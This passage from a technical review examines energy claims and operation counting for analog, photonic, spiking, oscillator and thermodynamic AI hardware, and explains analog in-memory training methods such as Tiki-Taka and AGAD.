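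Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the array represents each layer. They subtract the average from the inputs, so that the array handles only the variation, and add the average's contribution back digitally. They also mix the outputs so that no single one is unusually large. For example, a Hadamard rotation turns outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into four values of size 4, which halves the range the converter has to cover. The researchers mix the weights before writing them to the array, so the array produces the mixed values directly, and digital logic then undoes the mixing.

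With these changes, Phi-4 recovered to 72.2% in the simulation, and the digital steps added less than 1% to the model's operations. Under Büchel and colleagues' test conditions, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% with the method, compared with 79.7% after retraining and 72.9% without modification. The method helped small models less. Llama-3.2-1B reached 42.8%, compared with 45.5% after retraining. In all these tests, attention and the first and last layers ran digitally.

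Low-rank adaptation, another way to adapt a model, leaves the analog weights unchanged and trains a small correction. Li (2026) put the correction in digital circuits beside the arrays, which added 4% overhead per layer. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, applied a version designed for analog devices to models of up to 8 billion parameters and improved their predictions under analog noise.

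Feng and colleagues went beyond simulation, using a cluster of 16 flash-based chips for the matrix products with stored weights and running the rest of the model digitally. Llama-3-8B solved 74.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on digital hardware, but only 51.2% with the analog products. They attribute the drop to how most language models write. The model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so one wrong word can cause errors in everything after it.

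They compared it with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills in the words it is most confident about first. With 256 steps per answer, LLaDA's score dropped from 70.2% digitally to 62.8%. With 512 steps, it dropped only from 74.1% to 71.2%, but each answer took twice as long. Delaying uncertain choices therefore seems to help, but it requires more computation.

These results also cast some doubt on how far Karfakis and Gupta's recovery would carry over to everyday use. In their main tests, the model chooses among given answers, so early mistakes have little chance to accumulate. A test of their method on a real chip, with long written answers, would be more convincing.

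Feng and colleagues report that the flash cluster uses about 6 millijoules per step to run LLaDA, but this figure probably covers only part of the work. A standard diffusion step processes every position in the text. With only 100 positions and 8 billion weights, a step would take 800 billion MACs. The reported energy would then be about 8 fJ per MAC, a twenty-fifth of the best figure for IBM's 64-core chip.

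### Attention

Attention is harder to do in analog memory because the numbers it multiplies change as the model writes. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the KV cache, and it compares each new token with all the stored keys. Leroux and colleagues consider phase-change and similar memories too slow, power-hungry and short-lived for constant rewriting. By contrast, *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) treats rewriting as physically feasible. It finds that noise does the most damage when it affects the first tokens of a text or the most recent ones.

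Leroux and colleagues chose gain cells because they are quick to write. Their design passes the result of one array to the next as pulses, without digitising it, and reads only the final result with a simple counter. It also replaces softmax, the function that normally turns comparisons into weights, with a simpler one that analog circuits can compute. After some retraining, a simulated model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) scored about as well as the original on most tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it got 27.9% right, compared with 32.6% for the original.

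The simulated circuits used 6.1 nanojoules per token for each attention head, one of the parallel units that perform attention. Digital control accounted for about two-thirds of that energy. The researchers compared the total with measurements on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and calculated a 90,000-fold reduction.

The GPU was a weak baseline, though, because twelve small heads generating one token at a time leave most of it idle. One head with 1,024 stored tokens and 64 numbers per key and value performs 131,072 MACs per token, so the analog design uses about 47 fJ per MAC. A 90,000-fold difference puts the GPU at about 4,200 pJ per MAC, roughly 3,000 times the H100's best case.

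A fairer estimate starts from the energy needed to read the cache. Each stored number takes part in one MAC per new token, and fetching it from memory takes about 64 pJ at 16 bits or 16 pJ at 4 bits. The analog design would still use roughly 1,400 times less energy than the 16-bit fetch and 340 times less than the 4-bit one. This large advantage applies only to attention, and only if the whole cache fits in the arrays. Leroux and colleagues estimate 0.5 square millimetres per head, assuming denser cells than the ones in their energy simulation. GPT-2's 144 heads would take up 72 square millimetres, and a model that keeps 128,000 tokens in its cache would need 125 times as much area per head.

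### Energy claims and their baselines

Manufacturers usually state efficiency in TOPS per watt, or trillions of operations per joule. Dividing 2 by this figure converts all the claims to the same unit, picojoules per MAC.

| Hardware | Energy per MAC | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 64-core chip, fast mode | 205 fJ | Measured, matrix products at full load |
| IBM 64-core chip, accurate mode | 806 fJ | The same, in the mode used for the experiments |
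| IBM speech chip | 161 fJ | Best sustained figure for the chip |
| Gain-cell attention | 47 fJ | Simulated, attention only |
| EnCharge EN100 | 83 fJ | Vendor's rating, number format not stated |
| Nvidia Rubin, 8-bit | 210 fJ | Whole chip at peak speed and 1.8 kW |
| Nvidia Rubin, 4-bit | 100 fJ | The same |

In the accurate mode, IBM's chip used about four times as much energy per MAC as Rubin does at 8 bits, and eight times as much as Rubin does at 4 bits, which is closer to the precision of the IBM chip's weights. The comparison puts IBM's chip at a disadvantage because it is an older research chip made in a 14 nm process. It also leaves out the efficiency a GPU loses when it runs below its peak. An analog array that holds the whole model stays efficient when it serves one user at a time, whereas a GPU has to fetch every weight for that one user.

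The largest projections are for models that fit on the chip. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100 for such models. The A100 is the predecessor of the H100, which itself uses up to 14 times as much energy per 16-bit MAC as Rubin uses per 4-bit MAC. Much of a 40-fold lead could therefore disappear against a current digital chip at similar precision.

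Claims about two resistive-memory chips from Peking University differ because the chips do different work. The first, from 2025, solves matrix equations, finding the inputs that would produce a known output. Its designers report accuracy close to that of digital computing. A solver can reach such accuracy with imprecise cells by finding a rough answer, calculating how far off it is and solving again for the correction. This method is not a shortcut for a neural-network layer, because checking a matrix product exactly takes about as much work as computing it.

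The second chip splits a large table into two smaller ones, a method called non-negative matrix factorization. A recommendation service can use it to predict missing film ratings. Flash.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek press report on the January 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, says the chip ran up to 12 times faster than advanced digital processors and was over 200 times more energy-efficient. The tests used datasets comparable in size to those of Netflix and Yahoo. The report doesn't identify the digital processors or give their precision, and language models don't use this algorithm, so the 200-fold figure can't be applied to them.

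EnCharge's EN100, an accelerator for laptops and workstations that computes sums with capacitors, is closer to a product, but the company had not announced a shipping date by November 2026. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) gives the vendor's rating as 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS per watt. EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, cites 150 TOPS per watt for matrix multiplication alone in published chips and calls this 15 to 30 times better than digital. That implies 5 to 10 TOPS per watt for digital, which is roughly what Rubin achieves as a whole chip at 8 bits. The whole EN100 chip is about 2.5 times as efficient as Rubin if its rating also refers to 8-bit operations, but only about 1.2 times as efficient if it refers to 4-bit operations.

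Memory bandwidth limits the chip further. The EN100 can read 68 gigabytes per second from its 32-gigabyte memory. A 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights must read 7 gigabytes per token, so Peddie calculates a ceiling of about 10 tokens per second for a single chip. At that speed the chip performs about 0.14 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of its rating. Reading the weights, at a typical 5 picojoules per bit, takes 0.28 joules per token, nearly 500 times the energy of the multiplications.

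## Optical, spiking, oscillator and thermodynamic hardware

Crossbars multiply with electric currents. Optical processors multiply with light, while spiking, oscillator and thermodynamic devices replace some or all of the multiplication with pulses, synchronisation or random noise. Developers of all four claim large energy savings, but only some of the figures come from working hardware. The devices also differ in whether anyone could count their operations.

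### Multiplying with light

An optical processor can represent each input by the brightness of a beam. Passive optics can only dim light, so the weights must lie between 0 and 1. For the tiny layer with inputs of 3, 5 and 2, dividing the first output's weights by 4 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. The three beams leave with brightnesses of 1.5, 1.25 and 1.5. A detector that collects all three beams measures a total of 4.25, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct answer of 17.

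*Analog Photonics Computing for Information Processing, Inference and Optimisation* (Stroev and Berloff, 2023) reviews several ways to dim the light. In free-space optics, lenses spread the light over a spatial light modulator, a panel of pixels that each let through a set fraction of the light, and then gather it onto detectors. On a chip, the inputs can travel down one channel as different colours. A ring resonator, a tiny loop beside the channel, draws off part of one colour, and tuning the ring changes how much.

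Other chips use interferometers, which split a beam of light in two, delay one half and recombine them. With no delay, all the light leaves through one of two exits, while a delay of a quarter wavelength sends half of it to each. A mesh of N² interferometers can apply any N-by-N matrix, apart from an overall scale, but the light has to pass through about 2N interferometers in a row. If each one transmits 99% of the light that enters it, a mesh with 64 inputs delivers about 28% of its light and a mesh with 512 inputs about 0.003%.

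Homodyne detection avoids this by sending the weights as light too. A pair of detectors measures how an input pulse a and a weight pulse b combine:

(a + b)²/2 − (a − b)²/2 = 2ab

An input of 3 and a weight of 2 give 12.5 − 0.5 = 12, twice their product. The next two pairs of pulses add 10 and 12, bringing the accumulated charge to 34, twice the sum of the three products (17). Negative weights also work, because they make the difference negative. Stroev and Berloff point out that the number of components grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. However, the weights no longer stay in place, so the system has to fetch them from memory and turn them into pulses. This is worthwhile only if it uses each pulse for many inputs.

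### Long vectors and noisy detectors

A layer with N inputs and M outputs performs N × M MACs but needs only N conversions into light and M conversions back. If these take energies E_in and E_out, then

energy per MAC = E_in/M + E_out/N

At 1 pJ per conversion, a 16-by-16 layer uses 125 fJ per MAC, a 128-by-128 layer 16 fJ and a 512-by-512 layer 4 fJ. Crossbars share converters in the same way, but wire resistance limits their size. Optical layers have no wire resistance, so their main limit is optical loss.

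It also has a noise limit. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that expects n photons typically counts about √n too many or too few. To read b bits, the variance n should not exceed one-twelfth of the squared step width, the condition that gave the thermal bound for capacitors. The step is n/2^b, so

n = 12 · 2^(2b), and E ≈ 12 hν · 2^(2b)

Here hν is the energy of one photon, about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J at 1,550 nanometres, a standard telecoms wavelength. This is the capacitor formula with hν in place of kT, and hν is about 31 times larger than kT at room temperature. An 8-bit reading therefore needs at least 100 fJ of light, and a 4-bit reading at least 0.4 fJ. Spreading the 8-bit reading over 1,000 MACs reduces its requirement to 0.1 fJ per MAC. Losses and inefficient lasers raise these requirements, but photon noise does not explain the high energy use of current optical chips at low precision.

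Converting between light and electricity is a bigger problem. Light beams pass through each other without interacting, so a layer's activation function is hard to apply optically. Many systems therefore convert the light into electricity after each layer, apply the function electronically and convert the result back into light. Stroev and Berloff write that this conversion takes a significant portion of the energy and slows the process. They think optics is unlikely to replace electronics as the universal platform in the foreseeable future.

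### Lightmatter's processor

The strongest published test of an optical processor on ordinary neural networks probably comes from Lightmatter, an American photonics company. Its chief executive describes the processor in *A New Kind of Computer*, which accompanied a 2025 paper in *Nature*, as a package of six chips with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. It ran ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games without retraining, at accuracies approaching that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Earlier photonic processors had run only simple benchmarks, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. BERT is small by current standards, with about 340 million parameters in its largest standard version.

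Lightmatter used two techniques to get enough precision. One gives each block of numbers a shared scale, set by the largest number in the block, so that the optics handles only fractions between −1 and 1. The other amplifies the analog result before reading it. A sum of 128 products of these fractions could reach ±128, and an 8-bit converter covering that range has steps of 1. Typical sums are much closer to zero. Amplifying them eightfold shrinks the steps to 1/8, which adds three bits of precision but cuts off any sum beyond ±16.

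The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of light. Physics World reports that its four cores each hold a 128-by-128 matrix, so one pass through all of them performs 65,536 MACs. Lightmatter's article doesn't define "operation". If an operation is a whole MAC, the processor makes a billion passes per second and uses 1.2 pJ per MAC. If a MAC counts as two operations, it makes half as many passes and uses 2.4 pJ per MAC. Rubin, a current digital chip, uses about 0.9 pJ per 16-bit MAC, so the optical processor uses 1.3 to 2.7 times as much energy per MAC.

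Light accounts for only 2% of the power. The rest goes to electronics, including circuits that stabilise every photonic component against changes in temperature. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* adds that Lightmatter's design modulates the inputs optically but accumulates the products electronically. Better optics alone would therefore save little power. Lightmatter presents the processor as research and says its current business is connecting chips with light. It also concedes that data movement would limit overall efficiency even if computing took almost no energy.

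### Microsoft's optical loop

Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, took a different approach to conversion. Their machine, built mostly at Microsoft, keeps the signal analog until it has an answer. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine through modulators that hold the weights, and sixteen detectors collect the sums. Analog circuits apply the activation function and drive the LEDs again. Each round trip takes about 20 nanoseconds and performs roughly this update:

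s_next = α·s + β·W·tanh(s) + b + x

The list of numbers s is the machine's state, W holds the weights, x is the input, b is a trained offset, and α and β are constants. The loop runs until s stops changing, and it tolerates noise because later rounds partly undo an error. In the loop s_next = 0.5·s + 1, for example, the state settles at 2. If noise lowers it to 1.9, the next rounds bring it to 1.95 and then 1.975.

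The machine holds 256 weights, so Kalinin and colleagues ran a model with 4,096 optical weights by splitting it into 16 independent parts and running them one after another. Accuracy rose from about 95% to 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 86% to 89% on a similar set of clothing pictures. Much of each model ran digitally. The smaller model has 12,544 weights in its digital input layer and 160 in its digital output layer, so the optical part holds 2% of the total. But the optical part reuses its weights, and after 50 round trips it has performed slightly more MACs than the input layer.

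Microsoft's energy figure, about 500 trillion operations per second per watt at 8 bits (4 fJ per MAC), is a projection for future versions of its machine. Kalinin and colleagues call this over 100 times more efficient than leading GPUs, but the advantage over Rubin, which uses 210 fJ per 8-bit MAC, is about 50 times. The machine stores each weight in a modulator pixel, so a model with 8 billion weights would need the pixels of nearly 1,000 4K panels, or twice as many if positive and negative weights are stored on separate panels.

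Each round trip is equivalent to 256 digital MACs, but the total for a run is harder to determine because the machine has no clock and takes anywhere from several to thousands of trips to settle. An auditor could calculate the number of trips by dividing the settling time by 20 nanoseconds, the length of one trip, but would need a reliable record of the settling time for every run.

Optics & Photonics News' *Photonics takes the energy out of AI* describes an optical network from Aydogan Ozcan's team that generated artworks in the style of van Gogh, with more varied results than a digital model that needed 1,000 iterations. Typical image generators take only 20 to 50 iterations, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, so any reduction based on the number of steps would be 20 to 50 times smaller when measured against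 one of those.

### Computing with spikes

A neuron in a spiking network keeps a running total of the pulses it receives, each weighted by its connection. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own pulse. In many designs the total also leaks away over time, so older pulses count for less.

Suppose the inputs 3, 5 and 2 arrive as 3, 5 and 2 pulses. The first neuron, with weights of 2, 1 and 3, makes ten additions and reaches 17. If its threshold is 10, it fires once and keeps the remaining 7. The two spiking neurons together make 20 additions, more than the 12 operations in the conventional layer.

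Spiking networks do less arithmetic when most inputs are silent. If only 50 of 1,000 inputs send a single pulse, a neuron makes 50 additions where a conventional layer would perform 2,000 operations. Energy use also falls with activity, because circuits that receive no pulses use little power apart from leakage. At an average of two pulses per input, the neuron makes 2,000 additions and saves no arithmetic operations.

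Spiking chips suit a camera that reports only the pixels that change, or a medical sensor that waits for an irregular heartbeat. Kashif and colleagues note that neuromorphic systems do best on signals that are sparse in time, and less well on large batches of dense computation, such as training a language model. A GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, whereas a spiking chip must look up the weights of a neuron's connections whenever that neuron fires.

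Most well-known spiking systems are digital, including Intel's Loihi 2. Kashif and colleagues describe SpiNNaker, a large research machine, as mixed-signal, but it runs on ordinary digital processor cores. BrainScaleS, which they list beside it, does use analog neurons.

Results are hard to compare because developers have reported them in different units, such as synaptic operations per second, spikes per neuron or joules per inference. NeuroBench, a benchmark that academic and industrial laboratories proposed in 2023, measures accuracy, delay and energy on shared tasks. This helps buyers compare chips, but it doesn't convert spikes into training compute. Some spiking chips also adjust their weights while in use, which makes training harder to distinguish from inference.

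### The NorthPole test

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip, and its language-model test used an ordinary, non-spiking transformer with 3 billion parameters, derived from one of IBM's Granite models. Anyone can therefore count the operations in the normal way, and they come to about 6 billion per token.

Kashif and colleagues describe a server with sixteen NorthPole cards, each with 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, for a total of 3.1 gigabytes. The model's 4-bit weights take up 1.5 gigabytes, so they all fit on the chips, with room left for intermediate results. IBM compared the server with four Nvidia GPUs, the L4, L40S, A100 and H100, which store the weights in external memory.

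The GPUs also had 4-bit weights, so they did not have to fetch more weight data than NorthPole did. But their 16-bit signals kept them from using less demanding 4-bit arithmetic, so the comparison mixes the effects of on-chip memory and lower precision.

On-chip memory also limits model size. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 183 cards just to hold its 4-bit weights. Newer GPUs have caught up in memory bandwidth. Rubin reads its external memory at 22 terabytes per second, while a NorthPole card reads its internal memory at 13. NorthPole should still use much less energy per bit, since the data travels a much shorter distance.

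### How oscillators settle into an answer

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a metronome or a ring of transistors whose voltage swings up and down. Its phase is the point it has reached in the cycle. When oscillators influence one another, their phases shift. The Kuramoto model describes this with one equation per oscillator:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. For two oscillators with equal natural speeds and the same coupling K in both directions, the phase difference δ changes at a rate of −2K · sin δ. A positive K shrinks the difference until the oscillators swing together, and a negative K drives them to opposite phases.

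This becomes a computation when the couplings conflict. Three oscillators that repel one another can't all be in opposite phase, so their phases settle 120 degrees apart. For problems with yes-or-no answers, designers add a reference signal that forces each phase to either 0 or 180 degrees. Two oscillators then share one phase and the third takes the other. This separates two of the three pairs, the most that any two-way split can.

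*Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) connects such behaviour to computation through the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each element has a value s of +1 or −1, and the model assigns every pattern an energy:

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ bᵢ sᵢ

J gives the couplings, with each pair counted twice, and b pushes individual elements towards +1 or −1. With J = −1 for every pair and b = 0, three equal values have an energy of 3, and a two-against-one split has an energy of −1. A network that keeps lowering its energy finds the split. In larger problems, it may get stuck in a pattern that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

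### An image generator made of simulated oscillators

Unconventional AI, a start-up that raised $475 million in seed funding, has trained a system of oscillators to generate images. Its *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes a model that starts with thousands of oscillators at random phases. A smaller group represents the desired category, such as "volcano", and shifts the phases of the others through trained couplings. After a set time, the program reads all the phases, and a conventional neural network, the decoder, turns them into an image.

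Image quality improves with the number of oscillators. Researchers measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, Live Science reports scores of 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators and 8.76 with 4,096. On ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide, 16,384 oscillators reached 6.74. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* calls the results comparable to Stable Diffusion, but the company itself says that Un-0 matches the results leading methods had when they first appeared and that conventional generators are still better.

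The thousand-fold energy saving is a goal. Un-0 is a simulation on ordinary digital hardware, and The Next Web reports that Unconventional AI has not built a chip. The company writes that Un-0 "validates that modern AI workloads can run more efficiently on physical substrates". A simulation can show that oscillators can generate images, but it cannot show how much energy physical oscillators would use.

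Un-0's operation count depends on the time step, as it does for any simulated oscillator network. Its 16,384 oscillators have about 268 million couplings if each direction counts separately, so a simulation requires about 27 billion coupling evaluations for 100 steps and about 268 billion for 1,000 steps.

### What oscillator hardware might use

Two other projects estimate the energy of such hardware in more detail. In *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 4,096 nodes, one version with Kuramoto oscillators and another with continuous Ising values that a circuit could store as voltages on capacitors. The two versions scored 5.37 and 6.40 on CIFAR-10. Changing the category requires new couplings in Un-0, but here the couplings stay fixed and only one bias per node changes, which should be much easier on a physical chip.

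The Ising network would use a projected 110.6 nanojoules per image, based on a circuit simulation. Simulating the network digitally takes many passes through its 16.8 million couplings, and each pass would use about 1,700 nanojoules on Rubin, even at 4 bits and peak efficiency.

But the network needs a decoder to produce an image. With a decoder on analog in-memory hardware, the projected total is 5,900 nanojoules, of which the core accounts for only 2%. With the decoder on a GPU, the total rises to millijoules. In either case, making the core more efficient would barely reduce the total.

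Sun and colleagues also tested the Kuramoto version's decoder alone, giving it random numbers and a category. It scored 10.14, compared with 5.41 for the full system, both averaged over three runs. The oscillators clearly help, but a conventional network can achieve a good part of the result without them. On the same measure, Un-0 scored 8.86 with 4,096 oscillators. Because the training methods differ, the comparison doesn't show how much of Un-0's quality comes from its own decoder, but it is a reason to ask for a decoder-only test of Un-0.

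Wang (2026) is more cautious about wiring in *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, co-written with Unconventional AI co-founder Sara Achour. The paper estimates that a sparse grid, in which oscillators influence only their neighbours, would use 23 microjoules per image, about a hundredth of what digital alternatives use. This estimate extrapolates from an existing oscillator chip and covers only small greyscale images of digits and clothes. Connecting every oscillator to every other raises the figure to about 2.5 millijoules, which eliminates the advantage over digital hardware.

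Sun and colleagues also assume a fully connected network, and theirs generates larger images, in colour. Yet they project that the core would use over 20,000 times less energy than Wang's estimate of 2.5 millijoules. Both estimates could be right because the circuits differ, but a gap this large makes it hard to trust either until someone measures a chip.

Wang also found that the fixed physics limits what oscillators can learn. A designer can add layers to a neural network, but can't easily change how two oscillators affect each other. Changing the couplings several times during a run helped, as did adding hidden oscillators that do not appear in the final image. Both require more hardware or control signals.

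A narrower use is to replace one part of a conventional network. AIP's *Hybrid convolutional neural network yields energy-efficient approach with analog first layer* (2026) reports energy use thousands of times lower with oscillators as the first layer of an image classifier. By Amdahl's law, the whole system can save no more than the first layer's share of the energy, unless the new layer also reduces the work of the later ones.

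### Using thermal noise

Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise, which most circuits have to overcome, to draw the random samples that many statistical and generative models need. The noise makes the voltages in their circuits fluctuate, and couplings between the circuits make some combinations of voltages more likely than others. The probability of each combination is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is its energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so low-energy combinations appear most often.

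Thermal fluctuations in a circuit can be used to invert a matrix. Suppose two coupled voltages, x and y, have an energy of x² + xy + y². The corresponding matrix has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and its inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. In units of kT, the fluctuating voltages each have a variance of 2/3 and a covariance of −1/3, so recording them for long enough reveals the inverse without the need to calculate it directly. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent samples, so each extra decimal digit requires 100 times as many samples.

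Normal Computing, a New York company, has built something close to this, according to Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks*. Programmable circuits link a set of nodes, and the network operates at energies near those of thermal noise. Extropic, another start-up, designs circuits that switch randomly between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability. These circuits suit models whose variables take only a few values, while randomly fluctuating voltages are better for continuous variables.

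The most dramatic energy claim comes from Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who published a thermodynamic image generator in *Physical Review Letters* in January 2026. 3DTested's *Thermodynamic computing could slash energy use of AI image generation* reports a ten-billion-fold saving. The generator seems to be a design rather than a finished machine. Live Science writes that scientists "built" the computer, but 3DTested quotes Whitelam as saying that the research "suggests that it's possible to make hardware" for such tasks. It was tested by generating handwritten digits, and Whitelam cautions that competing with mainstream generators is a long way off.

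Comparisons with energies near kT easily produce huge ratios, such as the H100's factor of 500 million over the Landauer minimum. A thermodynamic computer also has to output its result, and a converter that needs 1 pJ per reading uses about 240 million times kT for every voltage it measures. An energy estimate that leaves out this step is a poor guide to how much electricity a complete system would use.

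Thermodynamic hardware has no obvious operation count either. A digital computer can invert a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix directly in about 2 billion operations. Simulating the jittering circuit that inverts the same matrix takes about 2 million operations per time step. Roughly 1% accuracy requires 10,000 independent samples, and if these are ten steps apart, the total is 200 billion operations. A regulator who counts the simulation instead of the direct method would therefore get a digital equivalent 100 times higher.

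### Related technologies and a comparison

Quantum computers manipulate superposed and entangled states, which could make them much faster for certain problems but not for neural networks in general. Reversible computers recover energy by not erasing bits, and their logic is still digital. Superconducting computers also usually process digital pulses, in circuits that have no electrical resistance but need cooling to a few degrees above absolute zero.

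| Work | Largest model | Measured or simulated | Energy claim | Baseline | Natural operation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter (optical) | BERT | Measured | 1.2 or 2.4 pJ per MAC, from its speed and power | Rubin at 16 bits: 0.9 pJ | Yes, MACs |
| Kalinin and colleagues (optical) | 4,096 optical weights, plus digital layers | Accuracy measured, energy projected | 4 fJ per MAC | Leading GPUs; Rubin at 8 bits uses 210 fJ | Yes per round trip, but the number of trips varies |
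| IBM NorthPole (digital) | 3 billion parameters | Measured | More efficient than all four GPUs | L4, L40S, A100 and H100 with 16-bit signals | Yes, ordinary digital operations |
| Unconventional AI (oscillators) | 16,384 oscillators, plus decoder | Simulated | 1,000-fold saving, as a goal | Today's machines | No; depends on time steps |
| Sun and colleagues (Ising circuit) | 4,096 nodes, plus decoder | Simulated | 5.9 µJ per image with an in-memory decoder | Image generators on an L40S GPU | Only for the decoder |
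| Wang (oscillators) | Generator of small grey images | Extrapolated from a chip | 23 µJ per image | Digital generators, about 100 times higher | No; depends on time steps |
| Whitelam (thermodynamic) | Generator of handwritten digits | Apparently simulated | Ten-billion-fold saving | Conventional digital image generation | No; depends on the reference method |

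## Training neural networks on analog hardware

Every language model in the analog tests so far was trained on GPUs and then moved to real or simulated analog arrays. Analog chips used this way don't affect the count of training compute. Non-digital hardware affects training thresholds directly only if it can also update the weights, which is much harder than computing with them.

### The three steps on an array

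Training starts with the forward product, which in the tiny layer turns inputs of 3, 5 and 2 into outputs of 17 and 27. If the correct outputs are 16 and 29, the errors are 1 and −2.

The backward product gives each input's contribution to those errors. It uses the same weights with rows and columns swapped, so the circuit applies the errors to the output wires and reads the currents on the input wires.

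- First input: 2×1 + 1×(−2) = 0
- Second input: 1×1 + 4×(−2) = −7
- Third input: 3×1 + 2×(−2) = −1

The array can use a single copy of the weights, but it needs drivers and readout circuits on both sides. In *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*, Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) built a memory cell with four transistors, two for forward reads and two for backward reads. The cell takes up about four times the area of an ordinary one-transistor cell.

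The last step is to update the weights. Each weight changes by its input times its error times a small learning rate, with the sign reversed. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first output's weights change by −0.03, −0.05 and −0.02, and the second's by 0.06, 0.10 and 0.04. The outputs become 16.62 and 27.76, both closer to the correct values.

These changes are too small for a coarse memory cell to store. A cell with 16 levels between 0 and 5 has steps of one-third, and the largest change here, 0.10, is less than a third of a step. If the circuit rounds every change to the nearest step, they all become zero and the layer never learns. A 4-bit weight may be precise enough to run a model, but training has to add up thousands of changes that are too small for a 4-bit weight to represent.

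The weight update also accounts for two of the six operations per weight and token. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a digital processor has to do 16.8 million multiplications per token to compute the update, while the array does the forward and backward products in one pass each. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do the update in the array as well. The circuit sends trains of brief pulses along the rows and columns, and a cell changes only when two pulses coincide. If a row carries random pulses in 50% of the time slots and a column in 20%, they coincide in about 10%, the product of the two. All the cells multiply at the same time. Rasch and colleagues estimate that their versions of this method run about 100 times faster than digital accumulation.

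### Why the weights drift

Real cells respond unequally to upward and downward pulses. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analyse this mathematically in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*. In a simple case, an upward pulse raises a weight w by Δ(1 − w/τ) and a downward pulse lowers it by Δ(1 + w/τ), where Δ is the basic step and τ is the largest weight the cell can hold.

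With Δ = 0.01 and τ = 1, an upward pulse raises a weight of 0.5 by 0.005, while a downward pulse lowers it by 0.015. One pulse in each direction therefore leaves the weight at about 0.49 instead of returning it to 0.5. Further pairs of pulses move it towards 0, its symmetry point, where upward and downward pulses change it by the same amount. Training produces such pairs all the time, because different examples call for opposite changes to the same weight.

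Wu and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent on these cells minimises the wrong quantity. Instead of the model's error f(w), it minimises

f(w) + (Σ/2τ) · w²

where Σ measures the noise in the gradients. If f(w) = ½(w − 0.8)², Σ = 0.5 and τ = 1, training settles at 0.53 instead of 0.8. More training doesn't help, because 0.53 is where the pull towards the right answer and the pull towards the symmetry point balance. In their simulations, a small convolutional network trained this way on MNIST levelled off at about 80% accuracy, while their corrected method stayed within a percentage point of digital training.

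### Tiki-Taka

IBM's Tiki-Taka algorithms reduce the drift by using separate arrays for the gradients and the weights. The gradient array receives all the frequent pulses. Its cells stay near their symmetry points unless a consistent gradient makes the pulses push them in one direction. The circuit periodically reads the array, subtracts the symmetry-point values stored in a reference array, and uses the difference to update the weights.

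According to Lee and colleagues, the first version of Tiki-Taka needed cells with about 1,000 distinguishable states. The second added a digital running total and sends a single pulse to a weight only when that total is large enough. This filters out noise, so the cells need only tens of states. In *Analog Resistive Switching Devices for Training Deep Neural Networks with the Novel Tiki-Taka Algorithm*, Stecconi, Bragaglia and colleagues (2024) reported a resistive cell with more than 30 states and a symmetry point only 5% off centre.

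The second version still depends on accurate reference values. Rasch and colleagues found that errors of a few percent in these values significantly reduced accuracy, and they proposed two remedies. One periodically reverses the sign of the incoming gradient and corrects for this when reading the array. For example, a gradient of 3 with a reference error of 10 gives readings of 13 and 7. The error cancels out when they are subtracted, leaving 6, which is twice the gradient. This method tolerates reference errors of up to about 25%.

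The other remedy, AGAD, combines the sign changes with a digital average of recent readings, which replaces the reference array. Both remedies trained benchmark networks to state-of-the-art accuracy in simulation.

Tests on real cells have been more modest. Rasch and colleagues mention an earlier hardware test of Tiki-Taka's second version on small tasks, which required storing the reference values digitally. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues reported the first implementation of AGAD on a resistive-memory array, which learned to reproduce a known set of weights with a low error of 0.005. This shows that the update mechanism works on physical cells, but the array did not learn a task from data.

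### Analog backpropagation from Cornell, IBM and RPI

Tiki-Taka can fail when the symmetry point is in the wrong place. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2024) presented a theory of analog training for cells with a simple, evenly balanced response. The 2025 paper by Wu, Xiao and colleagues, from Cornell, IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), tested the effect of shifting that balance and found that moving the symmetry point from 10% to 30% of the cell's range made Tiki-Taka perform worse than uncorrected analog training.

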